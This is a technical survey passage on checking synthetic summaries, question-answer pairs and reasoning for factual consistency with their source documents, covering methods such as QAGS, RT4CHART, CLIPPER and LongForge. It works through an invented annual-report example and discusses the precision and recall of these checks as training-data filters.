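The round-trip check and the chunk-against-document comparison both start from a question, but a summary doesn't come with one. A developer can have a model write questions about the summary, answer each one once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers.

### QAGS

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this comparison into a score called QAGS. It is the expected similarity between the answer from the source and the answer from the summary, over the questions that a model would write about the summary. If S is the summary and D the source document,

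score = E over q ~ p(q | S) of sim( p(answer | q, D), p(answer | q, S) ).

Nobody can average over every possible question, so in practice QAGS uses K = 20 questions and one answer from each text:

QAGS = (1/K) Σᵢ F1( M(qᵢ, D), M(qᵢ, S) ).

The procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary, and a model writes ten questions for each.
2. The program drops duplicates, very short questions and questions that the answering model can't answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
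3. The answering model answers each question from the source and from the summary.
4. The program computes the word overlap (F1) between each pair of answers and averages the results.

Take this invented summary of the annual report:

> The Northern division's revenue was $216 million. The division opened two plants, both in Ohio.

Three questions are enough to show how the score works.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the report | F1 |
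|---|---|---|---|
| How many plants did the Northern division open? | Two | Two | 1 |
| What was the Northern division's revenue? | $216 million | $209 million | 0.5 |
| Where are the new plants? | Ohio | No answer | 0 |

The score is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The outdated revenue figure earns half a point for the shared word "million". Averaging can also hide errors. If a longer summary had 18 more questions and all of them matched, it would score 19.5/21, or 0.93, with the same two errors. Developers filtering training data should therefore look at each mismatch, not only at the average.

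Wang and colleagues compared QAGS with human judgments of 474 machine-written news summaries. On the 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation of 54.5 with the human scores, where 100 is perfect agreement. ROUGE-2, a standard measure that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, had a correlation of 17.7, and the best of the other measures reached 29.7. On XSUM, whose one-sentence summaries follow the article's wording less closely, the correlation was only 17.5 for QAGS and 8.9 for ROUGE-2.

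They also inspected 400 of the XSUM questions by hand. For 8.25% of them, the article contained no answer, usually because the fact in the summary was made up. The model answered 32.5% incorrectly from the article, about four times as many. In another 8%, both answers were right but used different words, so the F1 score did not reflect the match. A filter built on these 2020 models would have thrown out many sound summaries. Current models read short articles much better, but they still often misread long documents.

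### Additions and omissions

Questions drawn from a summary cover only what the summary mentions. They can expose an added detail such as Ohio, but not an omission such as group revenue. A summary of one correct sentence can get a perfect score, and so can a complete copy of the source.

To find omissions, the developer draws the questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. For example, "What was group revenue?" can be answered from the report ($840 million) but not from the summary above. These questions will rarely find additions, because a model that writes questions from the report is unlikely to write one about Ohio.

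When a summary is used as a training target, additions do more direct harm than omissions, but an omission can still make an otherwise correct summary wrong. The $216 million figure is misleading only because the summary leaves out the restatement on page 41.

### Yes, no or unknown

A QAGS score of 0 can mean that the source contradicts the summary or doesn't mention the subject. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) distinguishes these cases by asking only questions that can be answered "yes", "no" or "unknown".

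| Answer from the source | Answer from the summary | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The same | Consistent |
| Unknown | Unknown | Consistent, but weak evidence |
| Yes or no | The opposite | Contradiction |
| Unknown | Yes or no | Hallucination |
| Yes or no | Unknown | The summary lacks the information |

The answer to "Was the Northern division's revenue $216 million?" is yes based on the summary but should be no based on the report, which reveals a contradiction. The answer to "Are the new plants in Ohio?" is yes based on the summary and unknown based on the report, which counts as a hallucination. These answers are easy to compare, but the result depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether Northern's revenue was above $200 million, the answer is yes based on either text, so the check misses the outdated figure.

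Gilhuly and Shahzad tested the method on short BBC articles. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote three or four questions about each summary, then answered them once from the summary and once from the article. For summaries by seven programs, 79 to 83% of answers were consistent, and 7 to 11% counted as hallucinations.

Much of this may be error in the check itself. One of the seven programs, TextRank, only copies two sentences from the article, so its summaries should be fully consistent, but they scored 80%, with 10% hallucinations. Gilhuly and Shahzad also had the model write questions with an answer key, then answer the questions from the same summary. Its answers matched the key only 83 to 87% of the time. Differences of a few points between the programs therefore mean little.

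Journalists' summaries of the same articles did much worse, with 62% of answers consistent and 18% hallucinations. The gap is too large for checker errors to explain, and an earlier manual review found that 37% of the English summaries in this collection contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. Journalists know more than they put in the article, and they write these summaries to attract readers. Gilhuly and Shahzad ask whether training on such summaries encourages hallucination, but don't test this. If it does, developers would need to check human-written summaries as carefully as synthetic ones.

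### Checking summaries of longer documents

*LongSumEval* runs the comparison in both directions. For coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document, and the score is the share that the summary can answer. For consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 question-answer pairs about the summary and answers the questions again from the document. Each pair of answers gets a similarity sᵢ between 0 and 1, and only values above 0.6 count:

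consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ, with sᵢ set to 0 if it is 0.6 or less.

With the threshold, Northern's outdated revenue figure would get no credit instead of the half point it gets under F1, so the three questions above would score 1/3 instead of 1/2. The coverage score is less strict because it doesn't compare the answers. The summary has an answer to "What was the Northern division's revenue?", so the question counts as covered even though the figure is wrong.

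The longest documents in the tests were 17 scientific papers and 17 government reports, which 12 systems had summarised. *LongSumEval* gives their average length as about 27,000 words. It also says that one-sentence news summaries average 105 words, so the figures are probably character counts, and the real average for the long documents is closer to 4,500 words. That would make them shorter than many of the chunks in long-document training.

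Kendall's tau measures agreement with human reviewers. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When the program compared answers by exact or partial match, consistency scores had a tau of 0.485 on the scientific papers but only 0.030 on the government reports. Other ways of comparing answers raised the tau on the government reports to at most 0.273, which was not statistically significant. Coverage scores agreed more closely with reviewers on those reports, with a tau of 0.515.

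These values are consistent with a ranking of the 12 systems by average score. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and a tau of 0.485 means that the check ordered 49 of them the same way as the reviewers. A tau of 0.030 means that it matched them on 34 pairs, hardly better than chance. Filtering training data is also harder than ranking systems, because a filter has to score each summary separately and can't average over 17 of them.

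Reviewers found the individual questions good, and 98% had an answer in the document. But only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should mention, so a summary can pass both checks despite an error or omission that no question covered. Of the replies that gave no answer, 12.5% were wrong because the text did contain one. When the model misses an answer in the source, a statement that the source supports looks like something the summary added.

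The method can also repair summaries by giving the model the unanswered questions, or the facts that didn't match, and prompting it for a new version. On scientific papers, this raised average coverage from 0.53 to 0.59 but lowered consistency from 0.78 to 0.73. Adding missing information gives the model more chances to make mistakes, so a developer who repairs omissions should check the new version for unsupported additions before training on it.

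No one has reported testing any of these three methods as a training filter. A developer who wanted to try one would draw questions from each synthetic summary, answer them from the full training context, and rewrite or remove the statements that led to mismatched answers. Discarding the whole summary would waste a lot of good text, because usually only a few of its many statements are wrong.

### Summaries built from summaries

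Many training summaries of long documents are made by having a model summarise chunks and then summarise those summaries. Meta did this for Llama 3 and also generated questions from the resulting summaries.

With a hierarchy of summaries, a developer can check each level against the level below, which takes much less reading than checking every level against the source. But the two approaches catch different errors. The table shows three statements that could appear in a final summary of the annual report.

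| Statement in the final summary | Chunk summary against its chunk | Final summary against the chunk summaries | Final summary against the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new plants are in Ohio (added in a chunk summary) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The new plants caused the growth (added in the final summary) | Nothing to check | Fails | Fails |
| Northern's revenue was $216 million (copied from page 12) | Passes | Passes if the summary of page 41 left out the note | Fails |

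The Ohio example shows how an error in a chunk summary carries over into the final summary. A check that compares only the top two levels will miss the error because it uses the chunk summary as the reference, but checking every level would catch it.

The error in the revenue figure is harder to catch. The summaries of pages 12 and 41 are both faithful to their chunks, but the page 41 summary is short and omits the restatement, the kind of detail short summaries tend to drop. The final summary therefore gives the wrong figure, even though it matches the summaries it was built from and every level passes a check for additions. Finding the error requires checking the final summary against the full report or checking the first-level summaries for omissions.

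*Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 582,900 questions, 75 for each of 7,772 books. The researchers split the books into sections of 12,000 tokens and chunks of 4,000, had a model summarise them, and generated the questions from the chunks and summaries. They prompted the model to use only the supplied text, but the paper describes no later check of the answers.

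One of their printed examples asks for a summary of a book. The target answer begins, "The text acknowledges D Alexander", referring to a volunteer credited with producing the electronic edition. The credit is at the top of the file, so questions drawn from this sentence would get the same answers from the summary and the book. Questions about the plot would immediately reveal that the summary's opening contains nothing about the story.

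Training raised the average ∞Bench score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 51.3 to 59.5, but lowered its score for summarising long texts from 27.6 to 24.0. It isn't clear that poor summaries caused the fall, since data made by smaller generators with the same recipe lowered the summarisation score less.

### Claims written from outlines

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, used compression on purpose. They wanted to train models to decide whether a statement about a novel is true, which often requires evidence from several chapters. A generator that sees one chunk can't write such statements, and a generator that sees the whole book makes many mistakes. So they shortened each book first:

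1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outlines the book chapter by chapter, with at most seven events per chapter. GPT-4o also writes a short summary of the whole book. The 479 books average about 90,000 tokens and the outlines about 8,700.
2. Claude writes pairs of claims from the outlines. One claim is true, and the other is nearly identical but has a false detail. Half of the pairs concern a single chapter and half combine events from at least two.
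3. Claude removes duplicates.
4. GPT-4o checks whether the chapter outlines support every part of each claim.

Duplicates made up 59.4% of the original claims, and the outline check removed only 2.4%. Pham and colleagues then reviewed 66 of the finished claims by hand, using six books they knew well. They compared these claims with 52 that Claude had written directly from the full text of the same books.

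| Result of the manual review | Written from the full book | Written from outlines |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 26.9% | 83.3% |
| Invalid claim or pair | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Explanation cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Claim gives away where the evidence is | 15.4% | 0% |
| Duplicate | 17.3% | 3.0% |

The outlines made the claims much better overall but hardly more valid. The two percentages for invalid claims correspond to six claims in each sample. Most of the improvement came from correct chapter references, fewer duplicates and fewer giveaways.

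The reviewers found about one in eleven of the 66 claims invalid, even though the outline check had approved them all. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. If it is 9%, about 1,700 of the full set of 19,000 claims are invalid. Pham and colleagues report that 98.5% of the accompanying explanations are grounded, but this figure calls for the same caution because the judge model compared the explanations with the outlines, not the books.

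Claude's poor accuracy on whole books was a good reason to check claims against outlines. On NoCha, a test of human-written claims about recent novels, Claude judged both claims in a pair correctly only 40.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. At that accuracy, it would reject many valid claims if it had to check them against the whole book. It can check claims against a short outline much more reliably, but this won't catch mistakes in the outline itself.

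Training on the claims raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 27.9% to 76.0% on a test set made with the same method and from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Without the book, the fine-tuned models scored between 14% and 25%, no better than guessing, so they hadn't simply learned to recognise false claims by their style. The experiment didn't include a training run on claims written from full books, so it doesn't show how much the outlines or the outline check contributed.

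Pham and colleagues think the gap between 76.0% and 32.2% is probably due to small details that human readers ask about but outlines leave out. Checking the finished claims can't reveal these omissions, because the missing details never became claims. The omissions also inflate the 76.0% score, since the test claims came from outlines that left out the same details.

A compromise would be to use the outline only to find the relevant chapters, then check the claim against their full text. Chapters in these books average about 4,000 tokens, so checking a claim that combines two or three chapters would take 8,000 to 12,000 tokens instead of 90,000. This would catch mistakes in the outline, but it would still miss a later chapter that reverses what an earlier one said, as the last chapter of a detective novel often does.

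## Checking each claim against chunks and then the whole text

A developer can have a judge model decide whether the text supports the generated answer, instead of comparing that answer with a second one. No model has to answer the question again, and the method also works on explanations and summaries that are too long to compare easily.

### Asking a judge directly

In *Ext2Gen*, Song, Choi and Kim (2025) used a judge of this kind to clean training data for retrieval-augmented generation. They started with 20,000 question-answer pairs, each attached to the passage it came from. GPT-4o had written 12,000 of them from 256-word chunks of news stories, medical papers and government reports, and the rest came from existing question sets. Llama 3.3 70B checked each question and answer against its chunk and labeled the pair "Supported" or "Not Supported". Like NVIDIA, Song and colleagues chose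 a judge from a different model family than the generator. About 18,000 pairs remained after filtering. They didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

For training, they mixed each source chunk with up to 25 others that a search had found for the same question. To ensure these were irrelevant, they ran the same judge on them and removed any that supported the answer. But the judge could only mark a chunk as supporting the answer or not. Suppose the source chunk is page 12 of the annual report, the answer is $216 million, and the search also returns page 41. The judge will correctly reply "Not Supported" for page 41, so the page stays in the training input as irrelevant text, and the model learns to ignore the correction on it. A third option, "Contradicted", would have exposed the problem.

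Judges also make many mistakes on this task. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) compared models on eleven sets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. The best model averaged 77.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.5%. The judges that compared short answers for Feng and colleagues were right 96 to 97% of the time. The tests differ, but deciding whether a text supports a claim seems much harder than deciding whether two short answers match.

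### One score for a whole answer

CuratorKIT, from Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), is a software library for preparing training data. Its judge gives each answer a grounding score between 0 and 1 and lists the supported and unsupported claims. By default, the library rejects answers that score below 0.7. It stores the source chunk with each pair, so the judge reads the same text as the generator rather than a similar passage found later by a search. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a separate and preferably stronger judge.

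A single score can hide an unsupported sentence, just as the average in QAGS can. Suppose the score equals the share of claims that the chunk supports. An answer with n claims, one of them unsupported, scores (n − 1)/n. It passes a threshold t whenever

n ≥ 1 / (1 − t).

An answer with one unsupported claim can pass a threshold of 0.7 if it makes at least four claims, and a threshold of 0.8 if it makes at least five. For example, an answer might state that Northern's revenue rose 8%, that it reached $216 million, that the division opened two plants, that it follows US food-labelling rules, and that the plants are in Ohio. Page 12 supports four of these five claims, so the answer scores 0.8 and passes at either threshold. A real judge won't follow the formula exactly, but its score can hide an error in the same way. CuratorKIT already lists the unsupported claims, so a developer could reject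 any answer with a claim on that list.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested the judge with a threshold of 0.8 on 3,507 dialogue replies whose faithfulness was known. A 14-billion-parameter judge passed 80% of the faithful replies, but only 36% of the replies it passed were faithful. A 35-billion-parameter judge passed 64% of the faithful replies, and 59% of the replies it passed were faithful. The published figures imply that fewer than a third of the test replies were faithful, so the results should look better on cleaner data.

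They also had generators plant errors in about a fifth of their question-answer pairs. Two filters, the grounding judge and a judge of general quality, then checked the pairs. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, the filters rejected 83% of planted contradictions from a 4-billion-parameter generator and 90% from an 8-billion-parameter one. They rejected 50% and 78%, respectively, of planted additions from model memory. Contradictions are easier to establish, which may explain the difference. With the smallest generator, the filters caught only about a third of either kind, perhaps because it often failed to plant the error as instructed.

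Filtering made little difference to the trained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset and scored its answers by their word overlap with reference answers. Filtering with the grounding judge alone raised the score from 0.523 to 0.537 for data from the weakest generator, lowered it from 0.558 to 0.554 for the middle one, and raised it from 0.573 to 0.576 for the strongest. The last two differences could easily be due to chance. Their separate faithfulness measure compares embeddings of the answer and the chunk, so a wrong revenue figure would barely change it.

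CuratorKIT can also try to repair a rejected answer by regenerating it with a stricter prompt or at a different temperature, which controls how random the output is. In the companion study, the judge rejected 1,993 of the 8,039 pairs from the 8-billion-parameter generator, and new attempts produced passing answers for 1,839 of them. Retrying saves a lot of data, but it also gives bad answers more chances to pass. If the judge wrongly approves one unsupported answer in ten, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four independent unsupported attempts will pass. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report a manual review of the repaired answers.

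### Splitting the answer into claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, check every claim separately, first against chunks and then against the whole text. They built the method to audit answers in retrieval-augmented generation, and its name refers to retromorphic testing, a way of testing software by working back from the output to the input. It has five steps:

1. A model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense alone. It keeps negations, quantities and dates, and it doesn't see the source text, which could otherwise influence how it words the claims.
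2. A program divides the source into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours. For every chunk, a judge labels each claim as entailed (supported), contradicted or absent.
3. The program combines these labels. A claim is contradicted if any chunk contradicts it. Otherwise it is entailed if any chunk supports it, and absent if none does.
4. The judge checks the claim again with the full text. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the judge also receives that chunk as a hint about where to look, but it has to find the evidence again and can change the label.
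5. The program flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or absent.

Under the last rule, nineteen supported claims can't make up for one unsupported claim. The method checks each claim separately, so reasoning in which one step depends on another may need a graph that links the steps.

The researchers' own example is a text about a software subscription. Its four sentences contain these facts:

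1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users can request one extension of seven days.

With chunks of two sentences that overlap by one, there are three chunks. The answer under test makes five claims.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Combined | Full text |
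|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Users don't need to verify their identity | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Absent | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Entailed |
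| The trial includes priority email support | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no chunk contains all three. When checked only against chunks, it therefore looks as unfounded as the claim about email support. Only the full text shows that the extension claim is supported. The answer fails either way, because three of its other claims are wrong or have no support.

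The annual report is a harder test of the combining rule. The table shows the labels a careful judge would choose for two figures.

| Claim about Northern's revenue | Page 12 | Page 41 | Combined | Correct label for the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was $216 million | Entailed | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| It was $209 million | Contradicted | Entailed | Contradicted | Entailed |

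Checking every chunk exposes the outdated figure, but the combined label also rejects the corrected one. The final check against the whole text can reverse that rejection only if the judge treats the number on page 41 as a replacement for the one on page 12. Yu and colleagues report that their method tends to flag faithful answers when the source contains conflicting passages, so documents with corrections are likely to cause the same error.

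### What the full-text check adds

Three measures describe how well a check finds flawed answers. Precision (P) is the share of flagged answers that are flawed. Recall (R) is the share of flawed answers that the check flags. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), the same formula as for word overlap but applied to answers instead of words. In a training filter, low recall leaves bad examples in the data, and low precision means many of the discarded examples were good.

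Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers based on supplied text. RAGTruth++ has 408 answers and RAGTruth-Enhance has 2,675. GPT-4o mini was the judge in every test. In the single-prompt version, the judge read the full text and the answer and marked the errors directly.

| Benchmark | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
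| RAGTruth++ | Single prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RAGTruth++ | Claims against chunks only | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth++ | Claims against chunks, then full text | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Claims against chunks only | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Claims against chunks, then full text | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |

The full-text check raised F1 by 0.036 on RAGTruth++ and left it unchanged on RAGTruth-Enhance, where higher recall offset lower precision. A developer with plenty of synthetic data might still accept the extra false alarms, because the check reduced the share of flawed answers missed on RAGTruth-Enhance from 11.9% to 8.0%.

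The free-trial example shows a different benefit from the one in these results. When the full-text check clears a claim that no chunk supported, it can only reduce the number of flagged answers, not raise recall. Recall rose on both benchmarks because the judge rejected claims that a chunk had seemed to support. Yu and colleagues suggest that the full text helps when supporting evidence is spread over several chunks, but finding more support would have improved precision, which fell slightly.

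They also conclude that splitting answers into claims and checking them locally produces most of the gain. That is true for locating errors within an answer, where F1 rose from 0.081 with the single prompt to 0.404 with the full method. For deciding whether to keep an answer, these steps added only 0.013 on RAGTruth++. This gain could be chance, since three repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.014.

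Vectara's commercial detector, which gives the whole answer one score, was right every time it flagged an answer in RAGTruth++ but missed 73% of the flawed ones. We would expect this if a mostly correct answer can score well despite an unsupported sentence. But the single prompt to GPT-4o mini missed only 37%, so the choice of model and threshold also matters.

### Chunk size and judge model

On RAGTruth-Enhance, precision depended on chunk size, while recall stayed between 0.895 and 0.921.

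| Sentences per chunk | Shared with the next chunk | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.743 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.840 | 0.772 |
| 35 | 5 | 0.838 | 0.778 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.831 | 0.771 |

Short chunks often lack the context that a judge needs to interpret a sentence. Shorter chunks also mean more chunks, and one mistaken contradiction is enough to change the combined label. The setting with the most chunks, 15 sentences per chunk with 10 shared, had the lowest precision. Chunk size made little difference from 25 sentences upwards.

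Yu and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, for both splitting and judging. Recall rose to 0.983 on RAGTruth++ and 0.992 on RAGTruth-Enhance, so the check missed almost no flawed answers, but precision fell to 0.808 and 0.663. F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on the first benchmark and fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on the second. *LEMON* (2026) reports a similar tendency in Qwen2.5-32B, which labelled unsupported passages in answers from three other models. In a reviewed sample, most of its errors were false alarms, and it rarely missed a clear hallucination.

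### Missing labels in RAGTruth

Some apparent false alarms are real errors that the original annotators missed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes RAGTruth as 17,790 answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with hallucinations marked by hand. When annotators re-reviewed the 408 answers in RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, a detector that found one of the missed errors would have been charged with a false alarm, lowering its precision.

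RAGTruth-Enhance extends the relabelling to the rest of the test set. A model first checked each answer, and its result differed from the original label for 1,546 answers, about 58%. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and found hallucinations in 676 answers that originally had none marked.

The 3,540 added passages mostly contain small errors that would be easy to overlook in training data too. Unsupported generalisations made up 39%, and mistakes with numbers or logic made up 25%. In one case, the source reported that 100 people were ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. Another 18% stated a tentative inference as fact. Only 8% came from prior knowledge, such as an answer that changed the name "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe".

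The new labels will usually still omit errors that both the annotators and the model missed, because the researchers kept the original label wherever the model agreed with it. They checked 70 of these cases and found more than 98% correct. RT4CHART also relies on a model and may miss the same unmarked errors, but missing them doesn't lower its measured recall. This could be one reason its recall was 0.89 on questions and 0.83 on summaries in RAGTruth-Enhance, but only 0.72 on the questions and summaries in RAGTruth++.

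### From retrieved passages to training data

RT4CHART's tests used answers based on retrieved or supplied text that was usually dozens of sentences long. The results would carry over to long-document training data only if the judge stayed accurate over thousands of sentences. A document of 128,000 tokens has roughly 5,000 sentences, or about 340 chunks at the default setting. If the judge wrongly found a contradiction in only one chunk in 1,000, a supported claim would still have a 29% chance of at least one false contradiction. The final check would then have to correct the label by reading the full document, and models often overlook evidence in long texts. There is little data on how well they would do. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues write in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that benchmarks with long source texts are "severely lacking", partly because it is difficult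 to have people label them.

The cost also grows with length. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the whole procedure cost about $0.01 per answer. With the default overlap, the chunks for each claim contain 1.67 times as many tokens as the document, and the final check for each claim adds the full document once more. An answer with five claims therefore requires reading the document about 13 times, or 1.7 million tokens for a 128,000-token document, compared with once for a single full-document run. Checking several claims in one prompt would avoid most of this repetition but lose some accuracy.

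The precision figures would hold only if the share of flawed answers were also similar, and that share varies widely between generators. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, under the original labels, the share for RAGTruth's questions ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. In RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues found 1.68 times as many flawed answers as the original labels had. That ratio and the 676 newly marked answers suggest that roughly 60% of the set is flawed. If so, RT4CHART flagged about 40% of the faithful answers with GPT-4o mini and about 80% with GLM-4.7.

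If 100 of 1,000 training answers were flawed, the check would flag 92 of them and 360 of the 900 faithful answers at the rates for GPT-4o mini. Its precision would fall from 0.78 to 0.20. Only 8 of the 548 remaining answers would be flawed, which would reduce the share of flawed answers from 10% to 1.5%. But the developer would lose 40% of the good answers, about as many as with the original round-trip check. Some of the flagged answers counted as faithful may contain errors that the annotators missed. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes than the models in RAGTruth, in which case more than 8 flawed answers would get through.

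Short answers need an extra step because the model that splits the answer into claims doesn't see the question, and "$216 million" alone isn't a claim. A developer should first combine the question and answer into a sentence, such as "The Northern division's revenue for the year was $216 million." The source text used for the check must also be the text used as context in training, for the same reason as in the comparison of chunk and full-document answers.

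Because the method identifies the failing claims, a developer could repair an answer instead of discarding it. Automatically deleting the flagged text would also remove correct text. On RAGTruth-Enhance, only 40% of the text RT4CHART flagged was part of a marked hallucination, since it often flags a whole sentence for one wrong detail. It is better to have a model rewrite the sentence using the evidence the judge found, then check the new version. If the judge found no evidence, as with the plants in Ohio, the model should remove the claim and keep the rest of the sentence.

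## Tracing each reasoning step to its evidence

Many training examples include written reasoning as well as a final answer, and a comparison of final answers leaves most of that text unchecked.

Take the question "Did the Northern division's revenue grow during the year?" A generator that sees only page 12 writes that revenue rose 8% to $216 million, so the answer is yes. A model with the full report finds the restated $209 million, works out from page 12 that revenue was $200 million the year before, and also answers yes. All the answers match, so the comparison of chunk and document answers keeps the pair, along with a sentence that gives the outdated figure. If r is the written reasoning and a is the final answer, training reduces

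−log p(r | D, q) − log p(a | D, q, r).

The first term covers every token of the reasoning, which ran to thousands of tokens in the AllSpark Team's data, while the answer "yes" is a single token. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from text that was not part of the comparison.

### Right answers with unsupported steps

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning that ten models wrote about supplied texts. When at least one step was unfaithful to the text, the final answer was still right 49.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose examples on which judge models disagreed, so the rate in ordinary data could be quite different.

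They also trained three small models with reinforcement learning, either rewarding only the final answer or adding a reward for steps that a judge model rated as faithful. The table shows the percentage of steps that a separate Qwen model classified as faithful.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
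| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answer made the reasoning less faithful in two of the three models. The step reward prevented this, and answer scores rose slightly too. However, the Qwen model that measured faithfulness had also helped label the step judge's training data, so both may miss the same errors.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested whether checking steps improves the selection of training data, using a model that searches Wikipedia rather than one that reads a long document. At each point, the model tries several possible next steps, and a program pairs a better step with a worse one for preference training. In one run, the program ranked steps only by how good the resulting final answers were, and in the other it added a bonus for steps that a judge model rated as logical and supported by the retrieved text.

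With the bonus, the share of preferred examples that succeeded despite a flawed step fell from 19.8% to 10.7%. After training, 26.8% of the model's right answers had a flawed earlier step, compared with 40.3% without the bonus. Average exact match rose from 32.7 to 34.5. "Flawed" is defined broadly and includes vague searches and steps that only repeat earlier ones. The accuracy gain depended on the size of the bonus. When Kim and colleagues raised its weight from 0.3 to 0.5, exact match fell to 31.4, lower than with no bonus.

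### Linking answers to evidence

*LongForge*, which a team at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in October 2026, applies step-level checking to long documents. Its analyzer takes a finished document, question and answer, and works out which evidence each answer sentence depends on:

1. A program splits the document into chunks of at most 1,200 characters, numbers every sentence, and splits the answer into sentences.
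2. A model lists the separate things the question asks for. It doesn't see the answer, which could influence the list.
3. The model reads each chunk and gives the numbers of any sentences that support part of the answer or respond to part of the question. The program copies these sentences word for word.
4. The model links the evidence and the answer sentences into a graph. Each reasoning step leads from one or more inputs, which can be evidence or other answer sentences, to one answer sentence. An answer sentence with no inputs is isolated.
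5. The program checks that the graph has no loops and that every conclusion leads back to evidence. If not, the model tries again, up to three times.
6. The model judges whether the inputs of each step establish its output, and which parts of the question the answer covers.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does all of the model's work. It makes only these small judgments, and the program calculates four measures from them:

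- Breadth (B) is the number of separate evidence passages that the answer uses.
- Depth (P) is the number of steps on the longest path from evidence to a sentence that directly answers the question. Steps that only reword their inputs don't count.
- Correctness (R) is the number of supported steps divided by the number of all steps.
- Completeness (C) is the share of the things asked for that the answer covers. Isolated sentences don't count as covering anything.

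*LongCrafter* (2026) works in the opposite order, building an evidence graph and then writing questions from it. This ensures the document contains a chain of evidence, but the written answer might not follow that chain, so *LongForge* reconstructs the graph from the answer.

### A small graph

Suppose the question is "By how much did the restatement lower the Northern division's revenue, did revenue still grow, and what share of group revenue was it?" The table shows a six-sentence answer and the judgments a careful model would make.

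| Answer sentence | Inputs | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Northern division's revenue is restated from $216 million to $209 million. | Revenue on page 12, note on page 41 | Supported, but only rewords its inputs |
| 2. The restatement lowered revenue by $7 million. | Sentence 1 | Supported |
| 3. Revenue the year before was $200 million. | Revenue on page 12 | Supported |
| 4. Revenue therefore still grew, by 4.5%. | Sentences 1 and 3 | Supported |
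| 5. The two new plants caused the restatement. | Plants on page 12, note on page 41 | Unsupported |
| 6. Both plants are in Ohio. | None | Isolated |

The answer uses three evidence passages, so B = 3. The longest path runs from page 12 through sentence 3 to sentence 4, so P = 2. Four of the five steps are supported, so R = 4/5. The answer omits the share of group revenue, so C = 2/3.

Sentence 6 has no effect on any of the four measures. It isn't the output of a step, so it doesn't lower correctness, and the question didn't ask where the plants are, so it doesn't lower completeness. If a model corrected sentence 5 and added the missing share, the answer would score R = 1 and C = 1 with the Ohio claim still in it. A developer could prevent this by also rejecting answers with isolated sentences.

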